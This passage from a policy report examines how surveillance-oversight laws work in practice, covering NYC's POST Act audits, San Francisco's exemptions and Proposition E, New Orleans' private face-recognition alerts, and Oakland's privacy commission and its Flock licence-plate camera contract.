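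The NYC Department of Investigation also compared the camera policy with an internal operating guide and the manufacturer's manual. The guide forbade officers to arm the robot, but the public policy omitted this rule. The guide omitted the policy's requirement that the Chief of Department authorise each use. The policy listed no known safety issues, although the manual warned of broken bones and amputated fingers, told users to keep people at least two metres away, and advised against using the robot in homes. The police had used one inside a residential building in July 2023.

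All this concerned a machine that had been deployed five times, three times in 2021 and twice in 2023, including once with the fire department. Digidog was an obvious choice for scrutiny because it was conspicuous and people found it unsettling, but a tool's appearance is a poor guide to how many people it affects.

### The drone policy

New York's police had 14 drones when they announced their drone programme in 2018 and 98 by late 2024, and reportedly flew more than 4,000 missions in a year. The inspector general reviewed the programme in a December 2024 report from the NYC Department of Investigation, *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police*.

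According to the published policy, a single technical unit operated and supervised every drone flight, but at least five other parts of the department had run their own drone programmes without that unit's involvement. The policy also omitted several capabilities, including fully autonomous flight, night vision, two- and three-dimensional mapping, two-way communication and an attachment for breaking windows. The inspector general thought the police did not have to disclose another attachment, for dropping objects, because it collects no information. A registry of surveillance technology can therefore omit features that matter a good deal to people below the drones.

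The office had asked for evidence about a specific programme. It again could not determine whether the police followed their own policy, this time because the department supplied flight records for only the Transit Bureau.

The office made ten recommendations, all to update the document. The policy required one unit to run all flights, but other units were running their own. The office told the police to correct the policy and did not ask them to stop the flights. That is a natural response under a disclosure-only law, which mainly requires an accurate description, but it means the police can comply by changing the policy to match their practice. Under an approval law, the same change would normally need a council vote.

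### Whether the technology works

Even an accurate and specific policy would not show New Yorkers how well a technology performs, because the Act does not require that information. The NYPD publishes data on its drone deployments, but separately from these policies. Cities that follow the ACLU's template require annual reports, where performance figures would naturally belong, but the quality of those reports varies widely.

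Some entries in San Francisco's annual reports state only that the department's use followed its policy. A reader cannot check such a statement or use it to decide whether the technology is worth keeping. By contrast, San Jose's police published accuracy figures for their gunshot detection system, classing 64% of its 2023 alerts as true positives and 19% as false positives.

The remaining 17% were presumably alerts that officers could neither confirm nor rule out. Excluding them raises the system's accuracy from 64% to about 77% (64 ÷ 83), so a vendor and a critic could quote quite different numbers from the same data. The figures also don't include gunshots that the system missed. Even so, a council member can use them to ask questions that San Francisco's entries don't support, such as whether it is acceptable for about one alert in five to send armed officers to a shooting that did not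 happen.

### Rejection, then new legislation

The NYPD rejected 14 of the 15 recommendations in the 2022 report. According to the NYC Department of Investigation, it accepted 21 of the 24 that the inspector general issued in 2024 on all subjects, including all ten on drones. But accepting a recommendation committed the department to very little. At a council hearing in February 2025, Council Member Yusef Salaam still listed vague policies, grouping and unaddressed recommendations among the problems (summarized in citymeetings.nyc, *Recent reports and ongoing challenges in NYPD's compliance with the POST Act*, 2025).

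The council then amended the Act through Local Laws 54, 55 and 56 of 2025. Local Law 56 requires a policy for every new and distinct surveillance technology. The amended Act also requires the police to describe the disparate impact of the technology itself, record each time they give surveillance data to an outside body, audit their use of facial recognition, and update the inspector general twice a year on the technologies they have. By early February 2026 the NYPD had rewritten all its policies.

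The NYC Department of Investigation's *DOI's Office of the Inspector General for the New York City Police* (2026), an annual report from April of that year, gives the status of all 32 POST Act recommendations:

| Status in April 2026 | 2022 report | May 2024 report | December 2024 report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 6 | 5 | 7 | 18 |
| Partially implemented | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Accepted in principle | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
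| Under consideration | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rejected | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| No longer applicable | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Most of the 18 implemented recommendations concern what the documents contain:

- **From the 2022 report:** separate policies for separate technologies, the technology's own disparate impact, known safety hazards, written rules for editing facial recognition images, an itemised list of technologies with their functions, and regular updates to that list.
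- **From May 2024:** a new policy for Digidog, fuller addenda for StarChase and the two apps, a limit on future grouping, a review of existing groups, and (again) disparate impact.
- **From December 2024:** the drones' full capabilities, their safety risks and disparate impact, pilot certificates for all operators, rules on visual observers, automated flight logs, and a reference to the separate policy on thermal cameras.

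The police have been slower to accept recommendations that would help an outsider follow the data. They have only partly implemented recommendations to name the agencies that can receive data, state the restrictions on each, and tell the inspector general which unit holds which data. They have accepted in principle recommendations to log every transfer to an outside body and to audit facial recognition regularly. The three unfinished drone recommendations concern who operates the drones, the chain of command, and which units keep the data. The police are still considering a recommendation to announce new policies by press release.

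The four rejected recommendations fit the same pattern. Two would have given the inspector general the data terms in vendors' existing and future contracts. Another would have created a working group with council members and advocacy groups, and the last would have added ways to monitor whether officers use each technology as its policy describes. (The recommendation that no longer applies concerned K5, which the NYPD no longer has.)

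"Implemented" also slightly overstates what the police did. In 2022 the inspector general wanted a separate policy for each technology. The 2026 report counts that as done, although the new policies still group tools that are similar in capability and use, which is the standard the office adopted in 2024. Digidog, for example, now comes under a policy called "Remote Controlled Robots: Tactical". Grouping similar tools is probably sensible, but it leaves the police to judge which tools are similar. In their latest updates to the inspector general, the police reported no newly acquired technology.

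The new legislation seems to have achieved much more than the recommendations did. Eight of the 15 recommendations the inspector general made in 2022 were still classed as "rejected" until the February 2026 rewrite, more than three years later. The office attributes all five of the implemented recommendations from May 2024 to the amended Act. Its reports did matter, since several of the amendments closely match what it had proposed, but it took legislation from the council to get the changes made.

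### Whether the annual audits are taking place

By April 2026, the inspector general had published three POST Act reports, dated November 2022, May 2024 and December 2024. None fully audited whether the police follow their policies. The first found the policies too vague to audit against, the second mainly assessed whether the policies disclosed enough, and the third lacked the records needed for a full audit.

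The NYC Department of Investigation published no POST Act report in 2025. It lists two reports on the police that year, one on senior officers' social media posts and a follow-up on the criminal group database. At the end of 2025, five investigations had been open for six months to a year. One of them could be a POST Act audit, but the annual report does not give their subjects.

The office has also lacked a permanent head. An acting inspector general supervised the April 2026 report, and the post was still vacant in May (Sussman 2026, *Mayor Mamdani Is Not Doing Enough on NYPD Oversight*). The Department of Investigation said it was waiting for a new commissioner to make the appointment. The rewritten policies should be easier to audit than the old ones, so an audit would be more worthwhile now than in 2022. Although the Act requires an annual audit, as of spring 2026 the office was not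 conducting one every year and had never conducted a full one.

The follow-up on the criminal group database gives some idea of what such an audit could find. In October 2025, the inspector general checked whether the police had made the changes they accepted after its 2023 investigation of the database. Among other things, it found a coding error that nobody could have detected from the published policy. Because of the error, people the police added at 16 or 17 may have stayed in the database for more than two years without a review.

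### Effect on deployment

The findings in the three POST Act reports include no case of the police cancelling or postponing a technology because of a filing. Two technologies went out of use for other reasons. The mayor's office ended the first Digidog pilot in April 2021, the same month the final policies came out, and described the robot as "creepy, alienating". The public had been reacting to seeing the robot on live operations and to its cost. The policy that covered the robot was about cameras and barely described it, so the policy is unlikely to have contributed much to the decision. Two years later, under a new mayor, the police bought two more Digidogs. The police retired K5 in February 2024, when its pilot ended.

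The Act may have discouraged the police from buying some technologies, and no report would record that. But in 2023 the police introduced five technologies without going through the 90-day procedure for any of them, which is evidence against such a deterrent effect.

There is better evidence that oversight changed how the police use technology they already had. They now have written rules for editing photographs before a facial recognition search, which could prevent some misidentifications. They have also changed how they add, renew and remove people's entries in the criminal group database. Both changes followed investigations in which the inspector general's staff interviewed officers and examined internal practice. The published policies gave the investigators a starting point and, for facial recognition, a false claim to disprove, but the investigators also needed the legal authority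 to ask for what the policies left out.

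## Exemptions and systems owned by others

A system can be missing from a registry because an agency filed late or did not recognise that it qualified. It can also be left out legally if the law exempts it or another organisation or person owns it. Most exemptions have a sensible purpose, such as sparing a council a vote on every printer, but several also exclude systems that residents would especially want reviewed.

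### Exempt types of technology

San Francisco's surveillance ordinance, the Board of Supervisors' *Acquisition of Surveillance Technology* (2019), originally exempted 15 types of technology. They include types that few people would want a hearing on, such as office equipment, firewalls, traffic-light controls, medical equipment and binoculars that cannot record.

Other exemptions are closer to police work. The ordinance exempts police dispatch, booking and case-management systems, and recording in interview rooms and holding cells. But it also names crime-forecasting software as surveillance technology. It is unclear which rule would apply if a vendor added a forecasting feature to an exempt case-management system.

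The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Surveillance Technology Ordinance Amendments* (2024) added two more exemptions in December 2024. One covers technology that already needs the board's approval under state law. The other covers information that a department needs to provide a benefit or service, if people give it voluntarily and the department neither shares it nor uses it for anything else. Someone who declines presumably goes without the benefit, so the choice is not entirely free. Together with an older exemption for databases of ordinary city records, the second exemption probably covers a good deal of software that scores benefit claims. This may partly explain why the city's list has no category for such software.

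San Francisco also has to interpret the exemptions. In November 2023 it removed email and marketing analytics tools from its list after deciding they were exempt, according to its *Surveillance Technology Inventory*. A registry can therefore get shorter even if departments keep using the same tools.

### The district attorney and the sheriff

San Francisco is both a city and a county. In California the district attorney and the sheriff are county officers, and state law forbids local legislation that would interfere with their power to investigate and prosecute crime. Making the sheriff wait for a board vote before using a tool in an investigation might well interfere with that power.

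The ordinance therefore lets either official opt out, one technology at a time. The official certifies in writing to the city's controller that the technology is necessary for an investigation or prosecution, and explains how the ordinance would obstruct that work. If giving the explanation would itself obstruct the work, the official can declare that instead. The board receives a copy and may hold a hearing, but the San Francisco Administrative Code gives it no power to reject the certification.

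The San Francisco Controller's Office found that the district attorney had exempted 26 technologies this way and the sheriff 22. Both offices argued in their letters that impact reports and use policies would help criminals avoid detection. Both exempted facial recognition software, which the ordinance forbids other departments to use.

The argument about detection is much stronger for some tools than for others. Publishing the location of a hidden camera would help a suspect. But the sheriff's exempt tools also include body-worn cameras and wearable alcohol monitors, and a person wearing an alcohol monitor already knows about it. The juvenile probation department has had an approved policy for its own alcohol monitors since October 2022, so such monitors can evidently be described publicly.

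This exemption leaves some public record because each certification must name the technology and the city posts the letters online. An outsider can at least learn what the two offices have. The auditors would also require use policies and reports from criminal justice departments, with the sensitive parts kept confidential.

The state-law problem applies to cities, but a state legislature can avoid it by imposing the duty itself. The Code of Virginia has a statewide reporting law that includes sheriffs, *Surveillance technology reporting by state and local law-enforcement agencies and sheriff's departments*.

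### Emergencies

Any San Francisco department may use surveillance technology without an approved policy in an emergency that involves imminent danger of death or serious physical injury. It must stop within seven days, or sooner if the emergency ends, and report to the board within 60 days.

Of the six police reports the auditors found, four were on time, one was eight days late and one was 45 days late. The police said that the first late report was also their first of this kind, and that staff had been unsure whether the ordinance covered the other incident. The auditors found both explanations reasonable. Still, the board received the report that was 45 days late about 105 days after the event, and the ordinance does not require departments to publish these reports.

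Other cities define the exemption differently. EFF reports that some count property damage as an emergency, and it fears the police would use this provision at large protests. In Berkeley, only the city manager can authorise emergency use. Yellow Springs, Ohio, has the strictest time limits that EFF found. It allows four days of emergency use and requires notice to the village council within ten days.

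If the police reported every use, the six reports suggest that they have not routinely avoided the ordinance this way. Since 2024 they have also had much less need to, because they can try a new tool for a year without an emergency.

### Proposition E and the trial year

Proposition E was a ballot measure that San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, sponsored in March 2024. Voters approved it by 54% to 46%, according to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco, California, Proposition E, Limit Police Department Administrative Task Time*. The legal text, in the San Francisco Department of Elections' *Proposition E* (2024), made three main changes to the surveillance rules:

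- **Drones.** The police may fly drones in vehicle pursuits and active criminal investigations without a policy under the surveillance ordinance.
- **Street cameras.** The chief of police may install fixed cameras in public places after a community meeting. Previously the Police Commission, a civilian body, had to find substantial crime at the location and significant support from the people affected.
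- **New tools.** The police may use any other new surveillance technology for a year without submitting a policy, and afterwards unless the board disapproves the policy.

The auditors also count the police's body-worn cameras as exempt, although the department has since drafted a policy for them.

Before the third change, the board had to act to allow a new police tool, but now it has to act to stop one. This also gives the mayor more influence. San Francisco's mayor can veto an ordinance, and under the old rule a veto could only block an approval. Now a mayor who supports a police tool can veto the board's disapproval, and the police can keep the tool unless the board overrides the veto.

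Supporters argued that the old process was slow and kept officers at their desks. Breed said police could not use cameras and drones in real time against car break-ins and retail theft. Matt Dorsey, a board member, pointed to a severe shortage of officers. Some evidence supports the complaint about delay. The San Francisco Police Department (2023) reported that its policy on cameras owned by others needed more than 12 hearings before five bodies. The department began drafting it in September 2021, and the board approved it a year later, though the police attribute part of the delay to competing ballot measures.

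A trial could also improve the board's decision, because a year of results is better evidence than a vendor's forecast. Reason's *Proposition E Would Make It Easier for Police To Surveil San Francisco* reports that one of Breed's staff told the board the measure gave the police a year "to experiment". But the code requires the police to submit a policy at the end of the year and does not require them to report the results of the trial.

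The ACLU of Northern California objected that the measure would let the police track residents without public input or oversight. The complaint about delay is a good argument for giving the board a deadline to vote, but a weaker one for letting a tool stay in use indefinitely without a vote.

The police have used their new freedom most visibly with drones, flying more than 600 missions a month by May 2026 (Melendez and Myers, 2026, *A look at SFPD's new drone program*). Six other city departments, including public works and the port, have drone policies that the board approved in 2021. The port needs an approved policy for its drones, but the police don't need one for the drones they use to investigate people.

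San Francisco police say drones, cameras and licence plate readers helped cut crime by 25% in 2025 and a further 20% in early 2026, according to KTVU's *Growing privacy concerns over SFPD drone program* (2026). Those figures do not separate the technology's effect from other influences on crime.

Despite its exemptions, Proposition E requires the police to publish the locations of the new street cameras. They must also report each year on crime near each camera before and after installation, and on how often the footage led to an arrest. These requirements are more specific than the ordinance's rules for approved technologies. The measure also sets rules for footage, including a 30-day limit on keeping it unless a captain decides that an investigation needs it for longer.

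Until 1 January 2027 the board needs eight of its 11 votes to change the drone and camera rules. After that a simple majority will be enough.

### Oversight by owner or by risk

The people counters in San Francisco's library went through the full review process, while the sheriff's facial recognition software and the police's pursuit drones are now exempt. The city Controller's Office concluded that San Francisco may be wasting effort on low-risk uses while exempting high-risk ones from any oversight.

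The auditors prefer San Jose's system, which sorts technologies by risk. A privacy office considers the technology's purpose, how sensitive or identifying the data are, and whether people receive notice or give consent. It can approve a low-risk use without a use policy. A mid-risk use needs a policy and a public comment period, and only high-risk uses go to the city council. San Jose had four full-time employees and one part-time employee working on privacy and AI, while San Francisco had assigned one person to its ordinance.

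Sorting systems by risk also has a weakness, because whoever assigns the rating decides how much scrutiny a system gets. San Jose at least has an office other than the one that wants the system assign the rating.

San Francisco's board rejected the recommendation. It replied that the committee administering the ordinance already takes a risk-based approach in practice, and that the city treats all surveillance technologies as having risk, for consistency. These two claims are hard to reconcile. The auditors marked the recommendation as contested.

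### How much of the known total has a policy

Counting exempted technologies lowers the city's coverage from about 63% to about 40%. The auditors counted 53 approved policies and a backlog of 31 older technologies without one. The district attorney and sheriff exempted another 48 technologies, which brings the total to 132.

The 40% is only a rough indication because it mixes policies with technologies, and one policy may cover several technologies. The dates also differ, since the first two counts are from August 2024, while the city dates the sheriff's exemption letter January 2024 and the district attorney's February 2025.

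The March 2026 list from the San Francisco Committee on Information Technology allows a better estimate because it consistently counts technologies. It contains 141 technologies, of which 93 have an approved policy. It includes none from the district attorney or sheriff. Adding their 48 technologies raises the total to 189 and lowers the share with an approved policy from the 66% the committee reports to 49%.

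The average hides a very large difference between departments:

| Department | Technologies with an approved policy | Known technologies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police, district attorney and sheriff | 3 | 81 | 4% |
| All other departments | 90 | 108 | 83% |
| Whole city | 93 | 189 | 49% |

The 4% figure is rough because the police list several similar forensic programs separately, and one policy could cover most of them. Even if the board approved all three police drafts that have passed review, the share would be only about 7%. These totals exclude the 17 exempt types, the drones and street cameras exempt under Proposition E, and anything a department has never reported.

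### Confidentiality and vendors' contracts

A registry can list a system but omit important information about it. San Francisco's annual reports must leave out anything that California's public records law exempts from disclosure. Some confidentiality is easy to justify. For example, when the police watch live video from private cameras, they report the census tract and withhold the owner's name and address.

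Contracts can also impose secrecy. Companies that sell surveillance technology often require the police to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which can have the same effect as an exemption, without a legislature having voted for it. Fidler points out that these agreements also keep the technology out of court, where a defendant might otherwise challenge it.

Few cities had dealt with the problem by 2020. Of the 14 local laws in Fidler's survey, three banned such agreements (Oakland, Lawrence and Yellow Springs), two required the city to make them public (Seattle and Berkeley), and nine did neither. Fidler found councils unexpectedly resistant to these provisions. That is a pity, because a city is the customer and can refuse to sign. The number of local laws has roughly doubled since then, so the proportions may have changed.

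A registry can include a system without making its entry public. The EU AI Act's database, for instance, has a non-public section for police systems.

### Systems the agency uses but does not own

Agencies get much of their information from systems owned by others. New York's police, for instance, run facial recognition searches through a federal programme's portal. A registry that lists only what an agency buys will miss such arrangements.

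San Francisco's ordinance covers some systems owned by others. A department needs an approved policy before it makes an agreement, even an oral one, under which an outsider regularly supplies data from surveillance technology. Otherwise, with few exceptions, departments may use whatever outsiders give them. This sensibly avoids a board vote each time a shopkeeper hands over footage of a robbery, but someone has to notice when occasional help has become a regular supply.

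The San Francisco Police Department has an approved policy that allows it to ask owners of private cameras for live access. Its *SFPD Non-City Entity Surveillance Camera Policy Quarterly Report* (2026) lists 11 such requests in the first half of 2026, which resulted in ten arrests. So a city can regulate and count its use of equipment it doesn't own, at least when the police have to ask for access each time.

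### Face-recognition alerts in New Orleans

Project NOLA, a nonprofit run by a former police officer, operates a private camera network in New Orleans. According to Bolts, the nonprofit buys and places the cameras, keeps the database of suspects, and monitors the footage from an office on the University of New Orleans campus. When its software matched a passing face to someone on its watchlist, an app sent an alert to police officers' phones without anyone having to request a search.

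The Washington Post revealed the arrangement in May 2025. Police had been using the network, which had more than 200 cameras, for at least two years, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial* (2025). (Other reports put the whole network at more than 5,000 cameras, so the smaller figure probably refers to those with face recognition.)

New Orleans police were banned from using facial recognition until 2022, though they had used it for years anyway. That year the council replaced the ban with an ordinance regulating its use (Axios, *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion*, 2025). Sarah Whittington of the ACLU of Louisiana told Michigan Public (2025) that the ordinance allowed some facial recognition, but not live recognition by an outside organisation. The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, said in an interview reported by ALT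 92.3 that the police "weren't sure it fully squared" with the ordinance.

Kirkpatrick paused the alerts in April 2025, after learning that some officers had downloaded the app. She says she made the decision before the story came out, which is correct, but the newspaper was already asking questions, and Axios connects the pause to them. Either way, the ordinance did have an effect once someone compared it with what officers were doing, though about two years passed before anyone did.

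The usual checks would probably not have found the arrangement sooner. It was informal, and the nonprofit supplied the cameras, so an auditor might have found no purchase to examine. San Francisco's rule on data regularly received from outsiders would cover a standing arrangement between the department and the nonprofit, but perhaps not individual officers who each installed an app. The city's ban on face recognition might not help either, because it now applies only to software and devices the city issues. The original 2019 text had no such limit.

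New Orleans then considered making the alerts legal. Biometric Update's *New Orleans police seek expanded facial recognition powers amid privacy backlash* reports that Kirkpatrick asked the council for access to them. She cited the attack on Bourbon Street on 1 January 2025 and a jail escape in May, after which Project NOLA's system had tracked one of the ten fugitives. The draft ordinance would have let the police or an outside operator monitor public places live and send automated alerts. It would have prohibited using the data for immigration enforcement or against people seeking abortions, but critics called these safeguards weak, according to Biometric Update's *New Orleans to vote on nation's first real-time facial recognition policing program*.

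The council postponed its discussion several times, and in August 2025 Council Member Oliver Thomas, who was running for mayor, withdrew the proposal. His campaign told Axios that it needed more study, including a review of a new state law on immigration enforcement. In December 2025 Kirkpatrick still said that officers would get no live alerts until the police were sure they were within the law.

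Police practice in New Orleans has twice gone beyond what the city allowed. The first time, the council changed the law to permit facial recognition. The second time, the police paused the practice, and the attempt to change the law failed, at least in 2025. Publicity probably explains much of the difference between the two outcomes. But the pause applied only to the police, and the city never had the power to switch off Project NOLA's cameras and watchlist.

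### Data and equipment shared with federal agencies

Federal programmes can give surveillance equipment to local police without any decision by the city council. Fidler found that ten of the 14 early ordinances addressed this. San Francisco's ordinance requires an approved policy before a department accepts federal money or donated equipment for surveillance, although Proposition E now lets the police submit their policy up to a year later.

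Data that go from a city to a federal agency are harder to follow. San Francisco's use policies must state which agencies may receive a technology's data. Until December 2024, the annual reports also had to state who had actually received data, what kind, and on what legal grounds. The 2024 amendments deleted that requirement, along with the one to report annual costs, and made the reports due every two years. The board said it wanted to reduce administrative work.

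A city ordinance also has no authority over equipment that federal agencies operate themselves. EFF's *Press Releases* (2026) describe a coalition's request in February 2026 that California revoke the permits for licence plate readers belonging to Customs and Border Protection and the Drug Enforcement Administration. The permits give the state some control over these readers, but a city registry of local agencies' systems would not list them.

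## How often elected councils reject or change a proposal

Elected councils very rarely reject a surveillance proposal outright. *Surveillance Ordinance Facts in California*, the best available count, covers the seven California jurisdictions that had surveillance ordinances by 6 January 2022. They had permanently rejected one proposal in total since the first of those laws passed in June 2016. None had ordered an agency to stop using equipment it already had.

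The seven jurisdictions had policies for roughly 190 types of technology, more than 130 of them in Santa Clara County, so one rejection is a rate of roughly half a percent. The rate is approximate because one vote can cover several policies and Santa Clara accounts for most of the total. If the rejection happened in one of the other six jurisdictions, their rate would be about one in 60.

Secure Justice, which compiled the count, does not name the rejected proposal. It says councils sent "several" others back to staff for more analysis or changes to the draft policy, but gives no number.

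Secure Justice wrote this document to persuade Portland, Oregon, to adopt an ordinance, and it offers the near absence of rejections as a reason not to fear one. If the document is biased, it probably understates the number of rejections. It also quotes the police chief of Davis, Darren Pytel, who had no real complaints about the process and said the council "has approved most of what we've asked for". The council may therefore have refused some requests, but Pytel gives no example.

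Independent research has not produced a better count. Of the 14 places that Fidler surveyed in 2020, seven were actively overseeing police technology, four were not, and three were too new or had too little public record to judge. The four inactive places were mostly small and may have had nothing to review. Only Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had both completed approvals and required changes to use policies. The full study, Fidler's *Local Police Surveillance* (2020), describes purchases that the process stopped or diverted, but does not count refusals. Seattle's council had approved eight police technologies by September 2021 and rejected none.

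More recently, Berkeley's council turned down a $1.4 million expansion of its contract with Flock Safety, which sells licence plate readers, according to Stop Flock's *Berkeley Extends Surveillance Contract With Flock Safety but Rejects Major Expansion*, a campaign site's summary of a KQED report. The expansion would have added drones, movable cameras, an investigative data platform and access to private cameras. City of Berkeley's *Public Safety Technology* (2026), a set of staff slides from 24 March, recommended what seems to be much the same package. By then Flock had accepted every contract change the city attorney's office proposed.

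The vote followed the leak of a memo in which the city attorney warned that Berkeley risked $30–60 million in liability. If the memo swayed the council, the most important information came from a leak rather than from the filings the ordinance requires. The council refused the new equipment but extended the existing plate reader contract for 12 months.

### Why the rejection rate is hard to interpret

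A council may reject very few proposals because it approves anything, or because it is so demanding that agencies bring it only proposals they are confident it will accept.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that agencies in each of two cities want to introduce 200 systems over ten years. In the first city, the council reads filings closely. Agencies there drop 60 systems before filing, withdraw another 40 when reviewers object, and tighten the rules for 50 of the 100 that reach a vote. In the second city, the council hardly reads the filings, so agencies bring it all 200.

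| | Strict council | Passive council |
|---|---|---|
| Systems agencies would like | 200 | 200 |
| Dropped before filing | 60 | 0 |
| Withdrawn during review | 40 | 0 |
| Put to a vote | 100 | 200 |
| Rejected | 1 | 2 |
| Approved with tighter rules | 50 | 0 |
| Approved as first drafted | 49 | 198 |

Both councils reject 1% of the proposals they vote on. But the first city ends up with 99 systems, about half of them under stricter rules, and the second ends up with 198, under rules the agencies wrote for themselves.

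The rate of rejections and changes can fall even while a council remains strict. A council that suddenly became strict would reject many proposals at first and fewer later, as agencies learned what it would accept. Someone who saw only the falling rate might conclude that the council was losing interest.

The most practical way to tell the two councils apart is probably to compare each policy's first draft with the version the council adopted, since both are often public. The comparison has to focus on substance, because a policy can go through many edits without changing what an officer may do. An agency that expects to bargain may also include a few provisions in its draft that it plans to give up.

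Withdrawn proposals are good evidence too, if the agency had already filed something. But agencies also withdraw proposals because a grant fell through or a vendor raised its price, so the timing and the stated reasons matter. Ideas that an official drops before filing leave almost no record.

Only a comparison with similar cities that have no ordinance could detect those. *Local Police Surveillance* includes a small comparison of how police used cell-site simulators, which imitate phone towers to locate phones. Oakland's police used theirs three times in 2017, each time in a homicide investigation. Baltimore's police log for 2014 listed more than 30 pages of uses, only about 14% of them related to homicides.

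Oakland's surveillance ordinance cannot explain the 2017 figure because the city passed it in 2018. The city's privacy commission, which predates the ordinance, might partly explain the figure. So might a 2015 California law that requires local governments to approve these devices at a public meeting. Fidler acknowledges that the two cities differ in many other ways.

A better study would follow many cities before and after they passed an ordinance. Even then, the ordinance's effect would be hard to isolate, because cities that pass these laws tend to have organised privacy groups, which might have blocked some purchases anyway.

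### What Oakland's privacy commission changed

The best evidence of amendments to proposals comes from Oakland. Its Privacy Advisory Commission has nine unpaid members, whom the mayor appoints and the council confirms. The commission votes on a recommendation for each proposal, and the council may ignore that recommendation without explaining why.

Oakland took most of 2020 to settle its policy on police drones. According to DeGroff and Cahn, the commission asked in February for changes to a report on emergency drone flights that seemed to have broken the ordinance. It also sent the draft use policy to a special committee because members worried about flights over large crowds. By early June the commission had approved the policy on the conditions that the police buy only drones whose capabilities the policy allowed and spend no city money on them. The council approved the policy with both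 conditions in December.

The first condition matters more for privacy because an officer can't use a function that the drone lacks. If a policy only forbids the function, an officer can still break the rule by pressing a button. The second condition had more to do with the city's finances during the pandemic.

Some of the commission's other changes were narrower. In March 2020 it approved a policy on live-stream cameras after adding a requirement that the police give written notice whenever they use the cameras to watch protests or other constitutionally protected activity. It also added a clause on consent before fire-safety inspectors photograph the inside of a property. In 2021 it asked for more recording, requesting that police body cameras keep more video from before an officer presses record.

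In two cases, the result went beyond edits to the proposal. In one, Oakland's Chamber of Commerce was to receive a $75,000 grant for cameras on private property in Chinatown, whose footage would be shared with the police. The commission raised concerns in March 2020 and later indicated that it could not recommend the grant. The proposal was withdrawn, and the money went to street lighting. A count of council rejections would miss this case, although it ended with no cameras.

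The other case began with a crime analysis tool that the police submitted for review in 2020. By reading the filing closely, commissioners discovered that the tool included a predictive policing function, which forecasts where crime will happen or who will be involved. They proposed a citywide ban on all such software and on biometric surveillance. The council agreed, and the amended ordinance passed in January 2021.

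Plate readers are a more mixed example. In 2021 the police were keeping plate data for two years, although the commission found that most searches took place within 48 hours of a scan. It could identify only one case in which the readers had been instrumental in solving a crime. That February it recommended that the council ban the readers for two years, largely because the police had not carried out audits or filed annual reports. The police kept using them while the dispute continued, partly in court.

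By late 2025, however, the police were proposing to keep the data for 30 days, a reduction of about 96%. The commission had pressed for a shorter period for years, so it probably deserves some of the credit. But 30 days is also Flock's usual setting, so Oakland might have adopted it just by changing vendors.

### Changes in other cities

Fewer changes are documented outside Oakland. *Local Police Surveillance* reports that Davis's adopted policy on Cellebrite devices, which extract data from phones, requires officers to get a warrant. In 2020, Berkeley's city manager tried to acquire panoramic street-imaging software without going through the ordinance's procedure. The mayor and several council members objected, and the purchase went back through the full process. Their objections affected how the city made the decision, though not necessarily the result.

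A committee of Cambridge's council asked good questions in October 2020 while reviewing technologies the city already used. It asked how many gunshots reported by residents the ShotSpotter detection system had missed, a number absent from San Jose's accuracy figures. It also asked about response times, arrests and which federal agencies can see certain data, according to DeGroff and Cahn, who quote the full request.

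Oakland may stand out partly because of its commission's makeup. San Francisco's equivalent had eight members in early 2022, and all but one were city officials. Seattle's working group had filled only four of its seven seats at about the same time, and its members were volunteers who had to read reports of more than 300 pages. Secure Justice argued in its advice to Portland that an ordinance without an expert commission would leave the original problems unsolved. Its executive director, Brian Hofer, chaired Oakland's commission, so the group was partly arguing for his own model, but the available record supports its argument.

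### Oakland's council overrules its commission

In the commission's early years, the council "easily and unanimously approved" each of its recommendations, according to Joe DeVries, then the city's chief privacy officer. That could mean the commission was influential, or that it seldom recommended anything the council disliked. A proposal in late 2025 was a much harder test of the commission's influence because the commission opposed it.

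Oakland had used 290 Flock license plate readers since 2024. The California Highway Patrol owned them, and its contract with Flock was about to end. Oakland's police wanted their own two-year, $2.25 million contract. It would also add 40 movable cameras, let residents and businesses share live video from their cameras, and combine all the data in a cloud database run by Flock.

Local News Matters reported that the commission voted 4–2 against the proposal in October 2025 because of the risk to privacy. Hofer and another member, Sean Everhart, resigned soon afterwards, citing the city's growing emphasis on mass surveillance. On 18 November the council's Public Safety Committee split 2–2, so the proposal failed there too. Ken Houston, who supported the proposal, then took an amended version to the full council.

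On 16 December 2025, Oakland's city council voted 7–1 to approve a contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras (Gokhale, 2025, *Oakland City Council votes to expand police camera network*). The debate lasted four hours, according to KTVU's *Oakland approves contract with Flock Safety for license-plate cameras*. Carroll Fife cast the only vote against, and Rowena Brown, who had voted no in committee, voted yes.

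The police argued that the cameras deterred crime. They reported that carjackings had fallen from 40 a month before July 2024 to 24 a month since the cameras went up, and homicides from 104 in 2023 to 55 in 2025. They also had only 509 sworn officers, against a recommended minimum of 877. Business owners and residents campaigned for the cameras. Houston called the cameras a "temporary Band-Aid" but said people from all over the city wanted them.

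These figures are weak evidence about the cameras' effect. They include no comparison with places that had no new cameras, and crime was falling for other reasons too. Local News Matters mentions one possible reason, a programme called Ceasefire that identifies people involved in violence and offers them help. The shortage of officers is a better argument, because it is a reason to try something even if its effect is uncertain.

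Opponents mainly feared that federal agencies would get the data and use them against immigrants or people travelling to California for abortions or gender-affirming care. This fear had some basis. A news organisation had reported in July that Oakland's data were used to answer requests from the FBI and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. The police called the report misleading or false, but confirmed that a Highway Patrol officer with lawful access had fulfilled a request in breach of state law. Oakland shared its plate data with 80 other agencies in California, so the data could still reach federal agencies even if Oakland's own officers followed every rule.

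Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy also cited a 2020 police memo reporting that fewer than 0.1% of scanned plates matched a vehicle of interest. Even a perfect system would have a low match rate, since police are looking for very few of the cars that pass, but the figure does show that nearly all the stored data concern people no one is looking for. A coalition letter, ACLU of Northern California's *Shut Down Flock Safety's Mass Surveillance Network* (2025), urged the council to reject the policy and the contract entirely.

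The council did change the deal. Particle.news' *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal to Expand License-Plate Camera Network* lists four amendments:

- a ban on sharing data with immigration authorities, or for other states' investigations of reproductive or gender-affirming care;
- a "two-key" approval for any new data-sharing arrangement;
- independent audits every quarter;
- a new request for bids from vendors within 18 months.

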